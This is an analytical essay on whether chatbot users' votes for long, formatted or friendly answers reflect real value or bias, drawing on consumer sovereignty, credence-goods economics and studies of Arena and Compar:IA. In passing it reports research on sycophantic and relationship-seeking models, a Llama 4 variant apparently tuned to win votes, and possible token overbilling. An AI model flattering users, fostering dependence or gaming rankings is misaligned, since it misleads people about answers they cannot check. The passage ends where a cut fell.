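# Is users' taste for polished AI answers real value or a bias? Consumer sovereignty and paternalism

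## Why people disagree about users' taste for polished answers

A chatbot can give the same information in one plain paragraph or spread it over a page of headings, bold phrases and bullet points, with a friendly opening line and an emoji at the end. People who compare two answers side by side tend to pick the longer, better formatted or friendlier one. Some of the companies and researchers who evaluate AI models call this tendency a bias and correct for it. Others regard it as a preference like any other, which a company has good reason to satisfy.

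Surge AI makes a harsh version of the complaint about Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public site that ranks AI models by users' votes. Surge is a data vendor with a commercial interest in how developers collect human judgments. It says Arena's visitors skim for two seconds and click on whatever looks impressive. In one of its examples, a user voted for an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, over an answer that got the difference right. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, so the error would matter to anyone who baked from the winning answer.

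Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built Arena, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in *Chatbot Arena*, their conference paper on the site. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Between July 2024 and July 2025 the surplus per user grew by 38 to 54 per cent. For the average user, smarter models accounted for 61 per cent of that gain and the rest came from attributes such as tone, readability and formatting, so this method counts a nicer-looking answer as a better product.

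Both positions resemble older ones in economics and ethics. Consumer sovereignty, a term the economist William Hutt helped to spread in the 1930s, is the view that producers should make what buyers choose, because buyers are the proper judges of their own good. Paternalism means limiting or steering a person's choice without their consent, for that person's own good. A person's revealed preference is what their choices, votes or payments show they prefer. Their considered preference is what they would choose with relevant information, time and reflection. Caoui works with revealed preference and acknowledges that it may not match objective notions of a model's capability. Surge argues, in effect, that voters would take back many of their votes if they looked more carefully.

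An override is any decision by an evaluator or developer to give users' expressed taste less than full weight. Overrides need not be paternalistic. For example, an evaluator who wants to know which model is best at chemistry can set aside votes for pretty formatting without judging what is good for the voters.

### What a preference vote records

A preference vote is a user's click for the better of two AI answers shown side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works on Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a voter cannot simply reward a famous brand. In the English-language comparisons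 that Caoui studied, users picked a winner 68 per cent of the time, declared a tie 17 per cent of the time and rejected both answers 15 per cent of the time.

A vote for answer A over answer B doesn't show why the voter chose it. They may have chosen A because it was correct, because it was easier to read, or because B began with an apology. The voter also pays nothing and, unless they use the answer, loses nothing if it is wrong.

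Arena then feeds the votes into a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method that turns wins and losses into one score per competitor, much like a chess rating.

Polish here means the features of an answer's presentation that can vary while its factual content stays the same. Arena's researchers began with length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. In 2025 Arena added emojis and sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, so friendliness now counts too. Length strictly fits this definition only when the extra words are padding, because a longer answer may instead contain a step of reasoning that the shorter one lacks.

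Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a voting site much like Arena that the French government runs. Of the formatting features they studied, bold text had the strongest association with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold than its rival had 19 per cent higher odds of winning, after they accounted for which model wrote each answer and for the other formatting features. This would turn an even contest into roughly a 54–46 one. The advantage is modest in a single comparison, but it goes in the same direction across most subjects, so it does not cancel out over thousands of votes as random carelessness would.

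### Why the votes matter to what companies build

People argue about users' votes mainly because the votes shape products as well as public rankings. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it to produce the kind of answer that human raters rank higher, whether the raters prefer it for good reasons or bad.

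Developers can also enter unreleased models in Arena under codenames to see which variants the public prefers, and Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*. Companies use high rankings in their marketing as well, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In 2025, Arena answered critics of pre-release testing by writing that helping providers identify their best models "is a good thing". Whether people agree depends a good deal on whether they think the models voters prefer are the best ones.

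In the best-known case, according to the software engineer and blogger Goedecke, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that seemed tuned for very long answers full of emojis, and it reached second place. The version Meta released came 32nd. Goedecke commented that users "might genuinely prefer slop".

In Caoui's data, the average answer contained about 6 bold passages in the summer of 2024 and about 18 a year later. Bullet points rose from 5 to more than 14, and answers doubled in length. Votes may not have caused this, since the models changed in many other ways that year, but one would expect the same trend if developers were building for voters. If voters are mistaken, their mistakes are shaping products that hundreds of millions of people use, but if they know what they want, evaluators who correct for their taste push those products away from it.

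### What "bias" can mean

People on different sides of this debate often mean different things by "bias", and much of the disagreement comes from switching between those meanings.

In the statistical sense, a bias is a factor that distorts the measurement of something else. Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, uses the idea this way in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which adjusts a ranking for "confounding factors" that include response length, formatting and loading time. It is reasonable to prefer a quick answer to a slow one, but that preference distorts the results if the aim is to find out which model writes the better text. Whether a factor is a confounder therefore depends on what one has chosen to measure. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this about their own list of style features,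 writing that what counts as a confounder "is to some extent up to our interpretation".

Critics such as Surge usually make a stronger claim, that users are making a mistake by their own standards. The user who asked about cake pans wanted a correct answer and chose a wrong one, believing it was correct. Calling that a mistake doesn't require an outsider's standard, because the user didn't get what they wanted.

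There is some evidence that errors like this happen at a moderate rate. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the research paper about the site, reports a check on 160 randomly selected comparisons, each between GPT-4-Turbo and an older or smaller model. Experts judged the answers blind and looked up the facts with a search engine. Ordinary voters agreed with the experts in 72 to 83 per cent of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79 to 90 per cent. The paper attributes the gap of 5 to 10 points mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This is a reason to take user error seriously, but it does not show that formatting caused the errors.

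"Bias" can also mean just a departure from the evaluator's standard. Surge reports that it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them, under the heading "52% Wrong". Strictly, the figure measures how often Surge and Arena's voters disagreed. It includes cases like the cake pan, where the voter would presumably accept the correction, and may include cases where the voter wanted a lively answer and Surge's reviewers wanted a sober one.

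The rate is also hard to reconcile with the experts' check. If every verdict were a choice between A and B, random picks would disagree about half the time. One likely reason for the difference is that the Arena team tested pairs in which the better answer was often easy to spot. Both parties also had a stake in the result, since Arena's builders were vouching for their own site.

If formatting distorts a ranking, the ranking is biased in the statistician's sense, but it doesn't follow that users were fooled, as the critic claims. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French ranking for formatting, length and vocabulary together, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. They offer two explanations that fit equally well. Presentation may sway users independently of content, or stronger models may organise their answers more clearly because clear organisation is part of answering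 well. If the second is right, the adjustment discards real information about quality.

They also checked whether removing the effect of formatting from the ranking made it agree better with independent tests of capability, as it should if voters had mainly been fooled by formatting. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly worse on all seven tests that had enough models in common with it. None of the differences was statistically clear, and each comparison rested on only 10 to 38 models. Tests of science, mathematics and coding are also not the obvious way to judge an answer to someone who asked for a recipe. So the result does not show that the voters were right, but it does remove what would have been the simplest evidence against them.

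The platform's own account is also unclear about what "bias" means. *compar:IA* (2026) lists answer style among the sources of bias in the votes, then describes the effect as "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference". Both statements can be true if "bias" means a confounder. If it means that users are judging badly, the first statement contradicts the second, which implies that nobody can yet tell whether the effect reflects a real preference.

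### A worked example

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 dollars to a user, a wrong one is worth nothing, and polish adds 1 dollar whether or not the answer is right. If a plain model is right 90 per cent of the time, its answers are worth 9 dollars on average. The value of a polished model's answers depends on how often they are right.

| Polished model is right | Value of plain answer | Value of polished answer | Better choice for this user |
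|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.00 | $9 + $1 = $10.00 | Polished, by $1.00 |
| 85% | $9.00 | $8.50 + $1 = $9.50 | Polished, by $0.50 |
| 80% | $9.00 | $8 + $1 = $9.00 | Tie |
| 70% | $9.00 | $7 + $1 = $8.00 | Plain, by $1.00 |

Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 10 cents to this user, so polish can make up for at most 10 points of lost accuracy. In general, the largest accuracy gap at which the polished answer is still worth choosing equals the value of polish divided by the value of a correct answer.

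The break-even gap shrinks as the stakes rise. If a right answer is worth only 2 dollars, a dollar of polish makes up for 50 points of accuracy. If a right answer is worth 100 dollars, it makes up for a single point. Harm from wrong answers also narrows the gap. If the user in the table would also lose 10 dollars by acting on a wrong answer, each point of accuracy is worth 20 cents, and polish makes up for only 5 points. The same person, with the same taste for polish, can therefore be right to take the polished answer about a film and wrong to take it about a medicine.

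In the row where the polished model is right 85 per cent of the time, the user chooses it and comes out 50 cents ahead. An evaluator who reads that vote as a sign of accuracy will rank the two models in the wrong order, because the vote also reflects polish. The user has made no error, so the evaluator can justifiably correct the accuracy ranking but has no grounds for telling the user to choose differently. An evaluator who thinks polish is worthless might still call the choice bad, but would be valuing polish at zero when the user values it at one dollar.

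At 70 per cent, however, a user who does not know about the gap believes the two models are about equally reliable, takes the prettier answer and loses a dollar on average by their own valuation. Going by polish is reasonable if well-organised answers are usually more accurate, and many chatbot answers resemble what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. The choice is still an error, because the user would have chosen otherwise had they known about the gap.

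Now suppose the user knows that the polished model is right only 70 per cent of the time and picks it anyway, giving up 2 dollars' worth of accuracy. The natural reading is that polish is worth at least 2 dollars to them and that the original estimate of 1 dollar was too low. A believer in consumer sovereignty would accept that reading. Someone more worried about haste and habit would ask whether the user would stand by the choice after thinking it over, since people can know a fact and still not give it due weight in a two-second decision.

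On these numbers, choosing the polished answer is an error only when the accuracy gap exceeds 10 points and the user is unaware of it. Both conditions depend on how much a right answer matters to the voter, how much they enjoy the polish, and how accurate they thought each model was, none of which a preference vote records.

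## The economic case that presentation is part of the product

William Hutt, the economist who did most to spread the phrase "consumer sovereignty", argued that if buyers directed production, governments, cartels and trade unions could not. In *Economists and the Public* (1936), he called consumers sovereign when they keep the power to demand or refuse goods and have not handed it over to political institutions. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* places the book in a decade when Hutt and his friends saw both fascism and socialist planning as threats to that freedom.

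Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Hutt gave only passing attention to consumer welfare and market efficiency, and rested his main argument for consumer sovereignty on political and social stability. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Hutt did not assume that consumers always know what is best for them. He thought that other people "moulded" our tastes and he disliked much of the mass culture of his day, but he still concluded that a liberal has to put up with "tastes of which we are unable to approve". Proof that people like bullet points for poor reasons would therefore not have persuaded him to remove them.

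### Three claims that go by the same name

People now use "consumer sovereignty" for at least three claims, and they do different work in an argument about polish.

The descriptive claim of consumer sovereignty is that producers end up making what buyers choose. This may well be true of chatbots, but it doesn't justify a taste for polish, because producers would cater to a foolish taste too.

The welfare claim is that people are better off with what they choose. If it holds, polish is a real benefit, and Caoui has to assume something like it to count a nicer-looking answer as a gain for users. It is also the easiest of the three claims to refute, because it fails whenever users choose something they would have rejected had they known more.

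The authority claim, which is the closest to Hutt's, is that buyers should decide what they get even when they decide badly. It is a reason to let users have polished answers, but it doesn't show that polish is worth anything or should count in a ranking. Every user can still have formatted answers when a ranking leaves formatting out.

The authority claim also fits a market better than a voting site. Lionel Robbins, a friend of Hutt's, compared market bidding to "a continuous election with proportional representation", and Hutt himself praised markets for serving minority demands. If 60 per cent of shoppers like decorated shoes and 40 per cent like plain ones, shops will normally stock both, but Arena's votes produce one score per model. If a developer enters a plain variant and a polished one, and ships the polished one to everybody after it wins 60–40, 40 per cent of users get the style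 they voted against. Anyone who accepts Hutt's idea of sovereignty should therefore care more about whether users can choose a style than about which style wins.

### Polish as a way of making answers cheaper to use

Hutt tolerated tastes he disliked, while the University of Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain behaviour without appealing to differences in taste. Stigler and Becker (1977) took their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, from the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. They read it to mean that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people, so there is no more point in arguing about them than about the Rocky Mountains. People usually read it to mean that an argument should stop once it reaches a difference in taste, because desires are given and nobody can call them mistaken. On Stigler and Becker's view, when two people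 behave differently, an economist should look for differences in prices, incomes, skills and knowledge.

In the theory George Stigler and Gary Becker set out in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), households combine the things they buy with their own time and skill to produce what they care about. For example, someone who has heard a lot of good music gets more out of each hour of listening, and so may listen more without any change in taste.

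A chatbot user, similarly, combines an answer with reading time and background knowledge to produce understanding. Headings and bold phrases help a newcomer find the point. Someone who already knows the subject needs less help and may find the same headings a nuisance. On this account, both users want understanding but differ in how much time and effort they need to reach it.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way. Let x be the amount of a product that a household uses and Z the amount it gets of what it really wants. Then

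Z = g × x,

where g rises with advertising. If a unit of the product costs p, a unit of Z costs p/g. Advertising therefore raises demand by lowering the price of Z, and tastes stay where they were.

Suppose a plain answer takes 10 minutes to read and use, and yields one unit of understanding, so that g is 1. If polish raises g to 1.25, a unit of understanding takes 8 minutes instead of 10, and the user has a good reason to prefer polish. But Stigler and Becker require only that advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product. If polish merely makes the answer feel clearer, the user still spends 10 minutes on each unit but thinks it takes 8, and picks the polished answer anyway. The theory explains why people choose polish but not whether they gain from it, so anyone who cites it to prove that votes for polish reflect real value is assuming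 the gain without evidence.

### Answers and presentation as complements

Becker later took a different approach with Kevin Murphy. Their 1993 paper, *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treats an advertisement and the advertised product as complements, meaning goods that each make people want more of the other. In a blog post after John Kenneth Galbraith's death in 2006, the economist John Quiggin discussed the model and compared advertisements to the salted nuts that a bar puts out to sell beer. In this model, an advertisement can add to people's enjoyment directly, without informing or misleading them. If an advertisement makes the wearer of some shoes feel like a basketball star, that feeling is part of what the buyer gets.

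If answers and their presentation are complements of this kind, presentation is part of the product. A user who prefers the more polished of two equally accurate answers has then picked the better product. Stripping out the formatting before comparing models is suitable for ranking accuracy but not product quality, because no user receives the stripped answers.

Complementarity between polish and correctness also changes how accurate a polished model must be to match a plain one. The earlier example valued a right answer at 10 dollars and added 1 dollar for polish, whether or not the answer was right. But clear headings help most when the answer is correct. Suppose that polish adds 1 dollar to a right answer and nothing to a wrong one. A plain model that is right 90 per cent of the time still gives answers worth 9 dollars on average. A polished model must now be right about 82 per cent of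 the time to match it, up from 80 per cent.

Good presentation may also make people more willing to act on a wrong answer. If that costs 2 dollars each time and q is the share of answers that are right, polish is worth q − 2(1 − q) dollars per answer, or 3q − 2. A model that is wrong more than a third of the time would therefore serve its users better without polish, and the polished model would need to be right about 85 per cent of the time to match the plain one. So if polish and answers are complements, the correct credit for bold text depends on how reliable the model is. An evaluator who subtracts the same amount from every answer takes too much from reliable models and too little from unreliable ones.

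However, complements need not be good for anyone. Quiggin points out that an advertisement can also sell a product by making people discontented with what they own, or by lowering the value they see in its rivals. Similarly, in a side-by-side vote, a beautifully laid-out answer may make the plain one next to it look careless. The formatted answer could then win without leaving the user any better off than if both had been plain, and the plain model's developer would have a reason to add formatting too, just to catch up.

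Becker and Murphy say that the market can supply too much or too little advertising, depending on how it affects consumers, on competition, on how prices and output respond, and on whether firms sell the advertising to consumers. Developers usually don't charge separately for polish, so they have no price from which to judge when users have had enough.

### What users do when they can switch polish off

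Quiggin takes a test from the model. If advertising is a good, people will pay for it, and if it is a bad, someone has to compensate them or force them to take it. He concludes that most advertising is a bad. Viewers sit through television commercials to get the programmes, and billboards take people's attention and give nothing in return.

Few people pay separately for bold text, but users can often remove it by asking for plain prose, which takes a few seconds of typing. Someone who makes that effort shows the developer that the polish makes the answer worse for them, while someone who types "make this a table" makes a similar effort to get more of it. The preferences of people who do neither are harder to infer. They may like the default, not mind it, or dislike it too little to bother changing it, and some won't know that they can.

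Some users ask for shorter answers and others for longer ones. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Length had less weight in the ratings of people whose written comments, including those from earlier conversations, had asked for brevity, and more weight in the ratings of people who had asked for longer answers. Developers can therefore use these requests to learn something about what each person likes. General statements of priorities were less useful, since people who said that an attribute mattered to them did not favour answers that scored higher on textual measures of it. Users' requests are probably a better guide to their taste for polish than survey answers. Because users ask for opposite things, a single correction for length will suit some of them and not others.

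*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) came closer to Quiggin's test, though for flattery rather than formatting. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and gifts, some after talking to a chatbot and some without one. Some participants used an ordinary chatbot, while others used one instructed to be more sycophantic, which agreed more, flattered more and raised more arguments for whatever the person already leaned towards. Participants then chose whether to use the same chatbot for a later decision, and that choice could take effect.

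Participants rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation users like best. This is good evidence for the consumer-sovereignty side, because critics often assume that people will always take more flattery if a company offers it. But the experiment did not test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one, which users might have liked even more. The sycophantic version also offered different arguments, so the experiment tested more than polish.

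The result also suggests that polish may have positive value in one amount and negative value in another. If so, Quiggin's test should apply to small changes in the amount of polish, and a developer can't conclude that users want more warmth just because they like some.

We learn much less from subscriptions, because one price covers the whole package. Anna and Ben both use a chatbot that costs 20 dollars a month. Anna values the answers at 30 dollars but dislikes the polish, which lowers the value to 25. Ben values the answers at 18 dollars and the polish at 5, for a total of 23. Both subscribe, and the company receives 20 dollars from each. It cannot tell from the payments that Anna would pay up to 5 dollars more for a plain version, or that Ben would cancel if the company removed the polish.

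To find out how much users value polish, a company would have to offer the same answers in polished and plain versions and track who switches, ideally after giving half the users each version as the default. If most users who started with plain answers switched to polished ones, and kept them even when they had to give something up, it would be hard to keep calling their taste a bias. Personality settings are a step towards this test, but they often change more than presentation.

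Preference votes are weaker evidence than either, because they are free to cast. Even paid choices are limited as evidence, since the model, as Quiggin notes, assumes that consumers know their own tastes and are fully informed. Someone who pays extra for polish because they believe polished answers are more accurate passes the test without necessarily valuing polish itself.

### Does it matter who created the want?

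Galbraith challenged this argument in *The Affluent Society* (1958), claiming that modern producers create many of the wants they satisfy. He called this the dependence effect. Stigler and Becker quote his view that the central function of advertising and salesmanship is "to create desires". Galbraith reasoned that satisfying a want can't be very urgent if the want exists only because a company created it. Applied to chatbots, the argument would be that people didn't want bold phrases and cheerful sign-offs until companies supplied them, so giving people more of them does little good.

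Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn almost all wants beyond food, shelter and sex from the society around them. He denied that this makes those wants unimportant, because most of civilisation would then be unimportant too. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and schools use writers' work to give children a taste for literature, yet few people think that this makes literature worthless.

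A taste for well-organised answers may come from using chatbots, just as a taste for Jane Austen comes from reading her, but that origin alone doesn't seem to make the taste a mistake. Critics who want to discount it need a reason beyond the claim that chatbots taught people to like bullet points.

But Hayek's reply also depended on a claim of fact. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he denied that any producer could, arguing that each is only one influence among many. Competitors push in other directions, and consumers learn from their neighbours' example and can always choose a different offer.

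### When the seller trains on the buyer's reactions

An advertiser in Hayek's day could see roughly whether a campaign sold more soap, while an AI developer can see which of two answers a person preferred, repeat the comparison millions of times, and change the product itself to match.

That difference alone does not refute Hayek. Training a model on votes moves its answers towards what people already like, which a believer in consumer sovereignty would want producers to do. A problem arises only if the answers also change what people like and the developer then trains on the changed reactions. The developer would then have partly created the taste, and the votes would no longer be independent evidence that the developer had given people something good.

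Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that if an AI system can alter what people want, or how strongly they want it, their using or buying it does not by itself show that they benefit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) Ruan adds that the more influence a system has over preferences, the more a company should have to show before it treats use as proof of benefit. People should know about the influence, be able to contest and reverse it, and endorse the resulting preference on reflection, and their well-being should be measured separately.

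The paper is conceptual and reports no data. It belongs to a much larger theory of value that includes spiritual and planetary well-being, but one can accept its point about taste without the rest. Its main weakness as a guide to overriding users is that it gives evaluators no evidence in favour of their own taste. Learning that a user's taste is partly the product of training only makes that taste weaker evidence of what the user really wants.

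Deliberate influence can't be the whole objection either. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a mathematical paper on welfare economics, distinguishes preference change in general from a "manipulation externality", in which one agent strategically shifts another's preferences. The distinction is useful, but on a plain reading the term also covers Hayek's schoolteacher, who deliberately tries to give pupils a taste for poetry. We need some other way to tell the teacher from the manipulator.

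Stigler and Becker's account of addiction suggests a possible test. Listening to music makes later enjoyment easier to get, so they call the habit beneficial. Heroin makes later euphoria harder to get, so a user may take more and more of it while enjoying it less. They argue that even the heroin user is better off than if someone had stopped him, but only if he accurately foresaw the consequences. On this view, the test is whether people's enjoyment keeps up with their wanting, and whether they could see at the start where the habit would lead.

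The best evidence on this concerns warmth and comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk on weekdays for four weeks to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People did not find the warmer versions more helpful, either overall or as time went on.

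Yet the warmer versions left people about 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. This is Galbraith's dependence effect in a randomised trial, since exposure to the product increased the desire for it while the pleasure faded. The effects were modest, though, and much of the rise in sadness over the month came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. The warmer versions were still ahead on engagement at the end, so users did have a lasting taste for warmth, but their measured preference was nearly three times as large in the first session as later. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train on such short-term ratings.

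Approval can also go wrong in more serious ways. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, a small share of the total, received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The paper allows that short-term approval may be a poor training target, or that many people may really want to hand decisions over, an explanation Hayek's defenders could accept.

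Competition, which Hayek relied on most, seems to work for some traits but not obviously for others. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Switching between sellers protects users less when every seller moves in the same direction. But the sellers may all be responding to the same real demand, and the trend alone doesn't show whether they are.

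The evidence on formatting is thinner. Bold text roughly tripled within a year in Caoui's data. If users have a fixed taste for bold text, its use should level off once answers reach the amount they like best. If seeing more of it makes people want more, its use could keep climbing. One could test this with an experiment like the one Kirk and colleagues ran on warmth, randomly assigning people to a month of plain or heavily formatted answers and then letting them choose. Until someone runs it, Hayek's reply is stronger for formatting than for warmth.

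How much the market can correct also depends on how quickly people find out that a product is worse than it looked. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) models this delay. A platform offers products of high or low quality, and some of the low-quality ones are "glossy", meaning that buyers get no bad news about them for a while. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and after that bad news arrives at a rate γ, so a buyer who keeps using a glossy product takes 1/ρ + 1/γ on average to discover the truth. That is two weeks if both rates are one a week, and about 53 weeks if gloss wears off at a rate of once a year and bad news still arrives at one a week.

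The model then assumes that the platform can use data from similar customers to tell which products are glossy, and that buyers do not realise this. When gloss is short-lived, buyers gain because the platform mostly uses this knowledge to steer them to better products. When gloss lasts, buyers lose because the platform profits from pushing glossy products, and having more products to choose from makes this worse.

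Polish can make an answer better as well as making it look better. When it hides a bad answer, competition can correct the problem more easily if users discover the error. If a chatbot recommends the wrong baking pan, the user finds out that afternoon and can trust it less next time. But a user who gets a confident, nicely formatted and wrong explanation of a headache may never find out, in which case a competitor can't win them over by being right.

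## When polish stands in for quality that buyers cannot check

Economists sort goods by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality, so they would put the advice about a baking pan and the explanation of a headache in different classes. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good, because shoppers can inspect them before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, because people learn what it is like by drinking it. Phillip Nelson set out these two classes in 1970, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Their example, which Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer (2025) quote in *Contesting fake news*, was the removal of an appendix. The operation was right only if the organ was diseased, and a patient who feels fine afterwards can't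 tell whether it was.

Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, count a taxi ride as a credence good when the passenger doesn't know the city and can't tell whether the driver took the shortest route. They add that a patient with medical training may judge a doctor's advice for themselves. Similarly, a doctor can often check a chatbot's explanation of a headache just by reading it, while most patients can't.

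### Which AI answers can users check?

| What the user asks for | When they can judge the answer | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday poem or a friendlier email | On reading it | Very little |
| Code, a recipe or a spreadsheet formula | On using it | Security holes, or errors on unusual inputs |
| A date, a statistic or a summary of a book | On looking it up | Any error, if nobody looks it up |
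| Medical, legal or tax advice | Often never | Whether better advice would have led to a better result |

One answer can belong in several rows. A programmer sees at once that code crashes but may not discover for years that it leaks passwords.

Polish is a search quality, since users can see headings, length and a friendly tone before using an answer. When they can't check the substance, they can still compare polish. On a voting site, this affects more than medical and legal questions. Someone who asks Arena for a program and votes without running it is judging an experience good before trying it. Polish may therefore carry more weight in votes than it would among people who had used the same answers for a month.

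### How experts can cheat

Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the common advice that when a mechanic says a part needs replacing, the car owner should ask him to put the old part in the trunk. The old part helps prove that he did the work, and a customer who knows about cars can also see whether it was broken.

In their model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes either. The expert finds out which problem it is and can then cheat in three ways:

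- Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a major problem.
- Overtreatment means giving the expensive treatment for a minor problem.
- Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

Only undertreatment leaves the car broken. Victims of overtreatment or overcharging drive away satisfied, with a working car and too large a bill.

Such cheating is common in some markets. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss field experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite another Swiss study, in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. One would expect such a gap if some patients agree to operations that they would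 refuse if they knew more, though doctors' families may also differ from others in health and habits.

A liability rule prevents undertreatment by obliging a self-interested expert to solve the customer's problem. Verifiability prevents overcharging because the customer can see and prove which treatment the expert provided.

In a common experimental test of these rules, solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer, and major and minor problems are equally likely. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one 6. A customer who goes to no expert gets 1.6. Experts set their prices in whole numbers and compete for customers.

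| Rule | What a self-interested expert does | Price | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always gives the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Verifiability | Gives the right treatment | 3 for cheap, 7 for expensive | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Liability | Solves the problem and always bills for the expensive treatment | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Without a rule, customers expect the cheap treatment, which works half the time and so is worth 5 to them. At a price of 4 they would gain only 1, less than they get by not buying, so experts can charge at most 3.

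Verifiability works through prices, because an expert will always recommend whichever treatment earns more profit. With prices of 3 and 7, the profit is 1 either way, so the expert gains nothing by lying. Customers will avoid experts whose prices reward dishonesty, but they can identify them only if they know what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "a very strong assumption". The model also assumes that customers are alike and accept the treatment once they have a diagnosis.

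In the laboratory, liability worked about as well as theory predicted. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that verifiability alone made little difference in the 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. They also report a later explanation, which is that equal profits keep selfish and kind experts honest, but not experts willing to harm a customer for no gain.

### How chatbots differ from mechanics

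A shallow answer to a hard question is a form of undertreatment. The mechanic's customer discovers undertreatment because the car still won't start, but many headaches go away even if the AI's explanation was wrong. Users of AI advice may therefore miss undertreatment, the one kind of cheating that customers in the model always notice. Liability is also hard to enforce when nobody can show that the advice failed.

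How users pay matters too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory study in which medical students tended to overtreat patients when paid for each service and undertreat them when paid a fixed amount per patient. Companies that use language models through a developer's servers usually pay by the token (a word or part of a word), which resembles a fee for each service. A monthly chatbot subscription is more like a fixed amount per patient.

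Charging by the token could even let providers bill for tokens the model didn't produce. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider could claim that the model had used four and charge double, and the customer couldn't prove otherwise. The paper shows that charging by the character would remove the incentive to do this. It establishes that providers could profit from misreporting tokens, but not that any provider has done so.

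On a flat subscription, by contrast, extra words use more of the developer's computing time but bring in no extra fee, so billing is a poor explanation for long answers in consumer chatbots. Developers have more reason to make answers long if users like them that way or take length as a sign of quality.

### Polish as a signal

Taking polish as a sign of quality can be perfectly sensible. Suppose half of all answers are sound. Of the sound answers, 80 per cent are polished, perhaps because better models also organise their text better. Of the unsound answers, 40 per cent are polished. Out of 100 answers, there are then

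- 40 sound and polished,
- 20 unsound and polished,
- 10 sound and plain,
- 30 unsound and plain.

Two in three polished answers are sound (40 of 60), compared with one in four plain answers (10 of 40). If a sound answer is worth $10 and an unsound one nothing, a polished answer is worth $6.67 on average and a plain one $2.50. So a user who can't check the content should be willing to pay up to $4.17 more for a polished answer, even if they get no pleasure from headings.

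Now add 1 dollar for pure taste, as in the earlier example. The user will pay up to 5.17 dollars for polish, and about four-fifths of that is an inference about soundness. Their choices alone don't show how much is taste and how much is inference. To separate them, one could tell the user which answers are sound and see how much they would still pay for polish. The 1 dollar would remain and the 4.17 would disappear. Economists have used a similar idea to study brands, by looking at what pharmacists buy for themselves. (The split is less tidy if polish and right answers are complements, as in Becker and Murphy's account of advertising, because the pleasure of polish then depends on soundness too.)

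The inference is correct only while sound answers are polished more often than unsound ones. In the following table, 80 per cent of sound answers are still polished, but the share of unsound answers that are polished varies.

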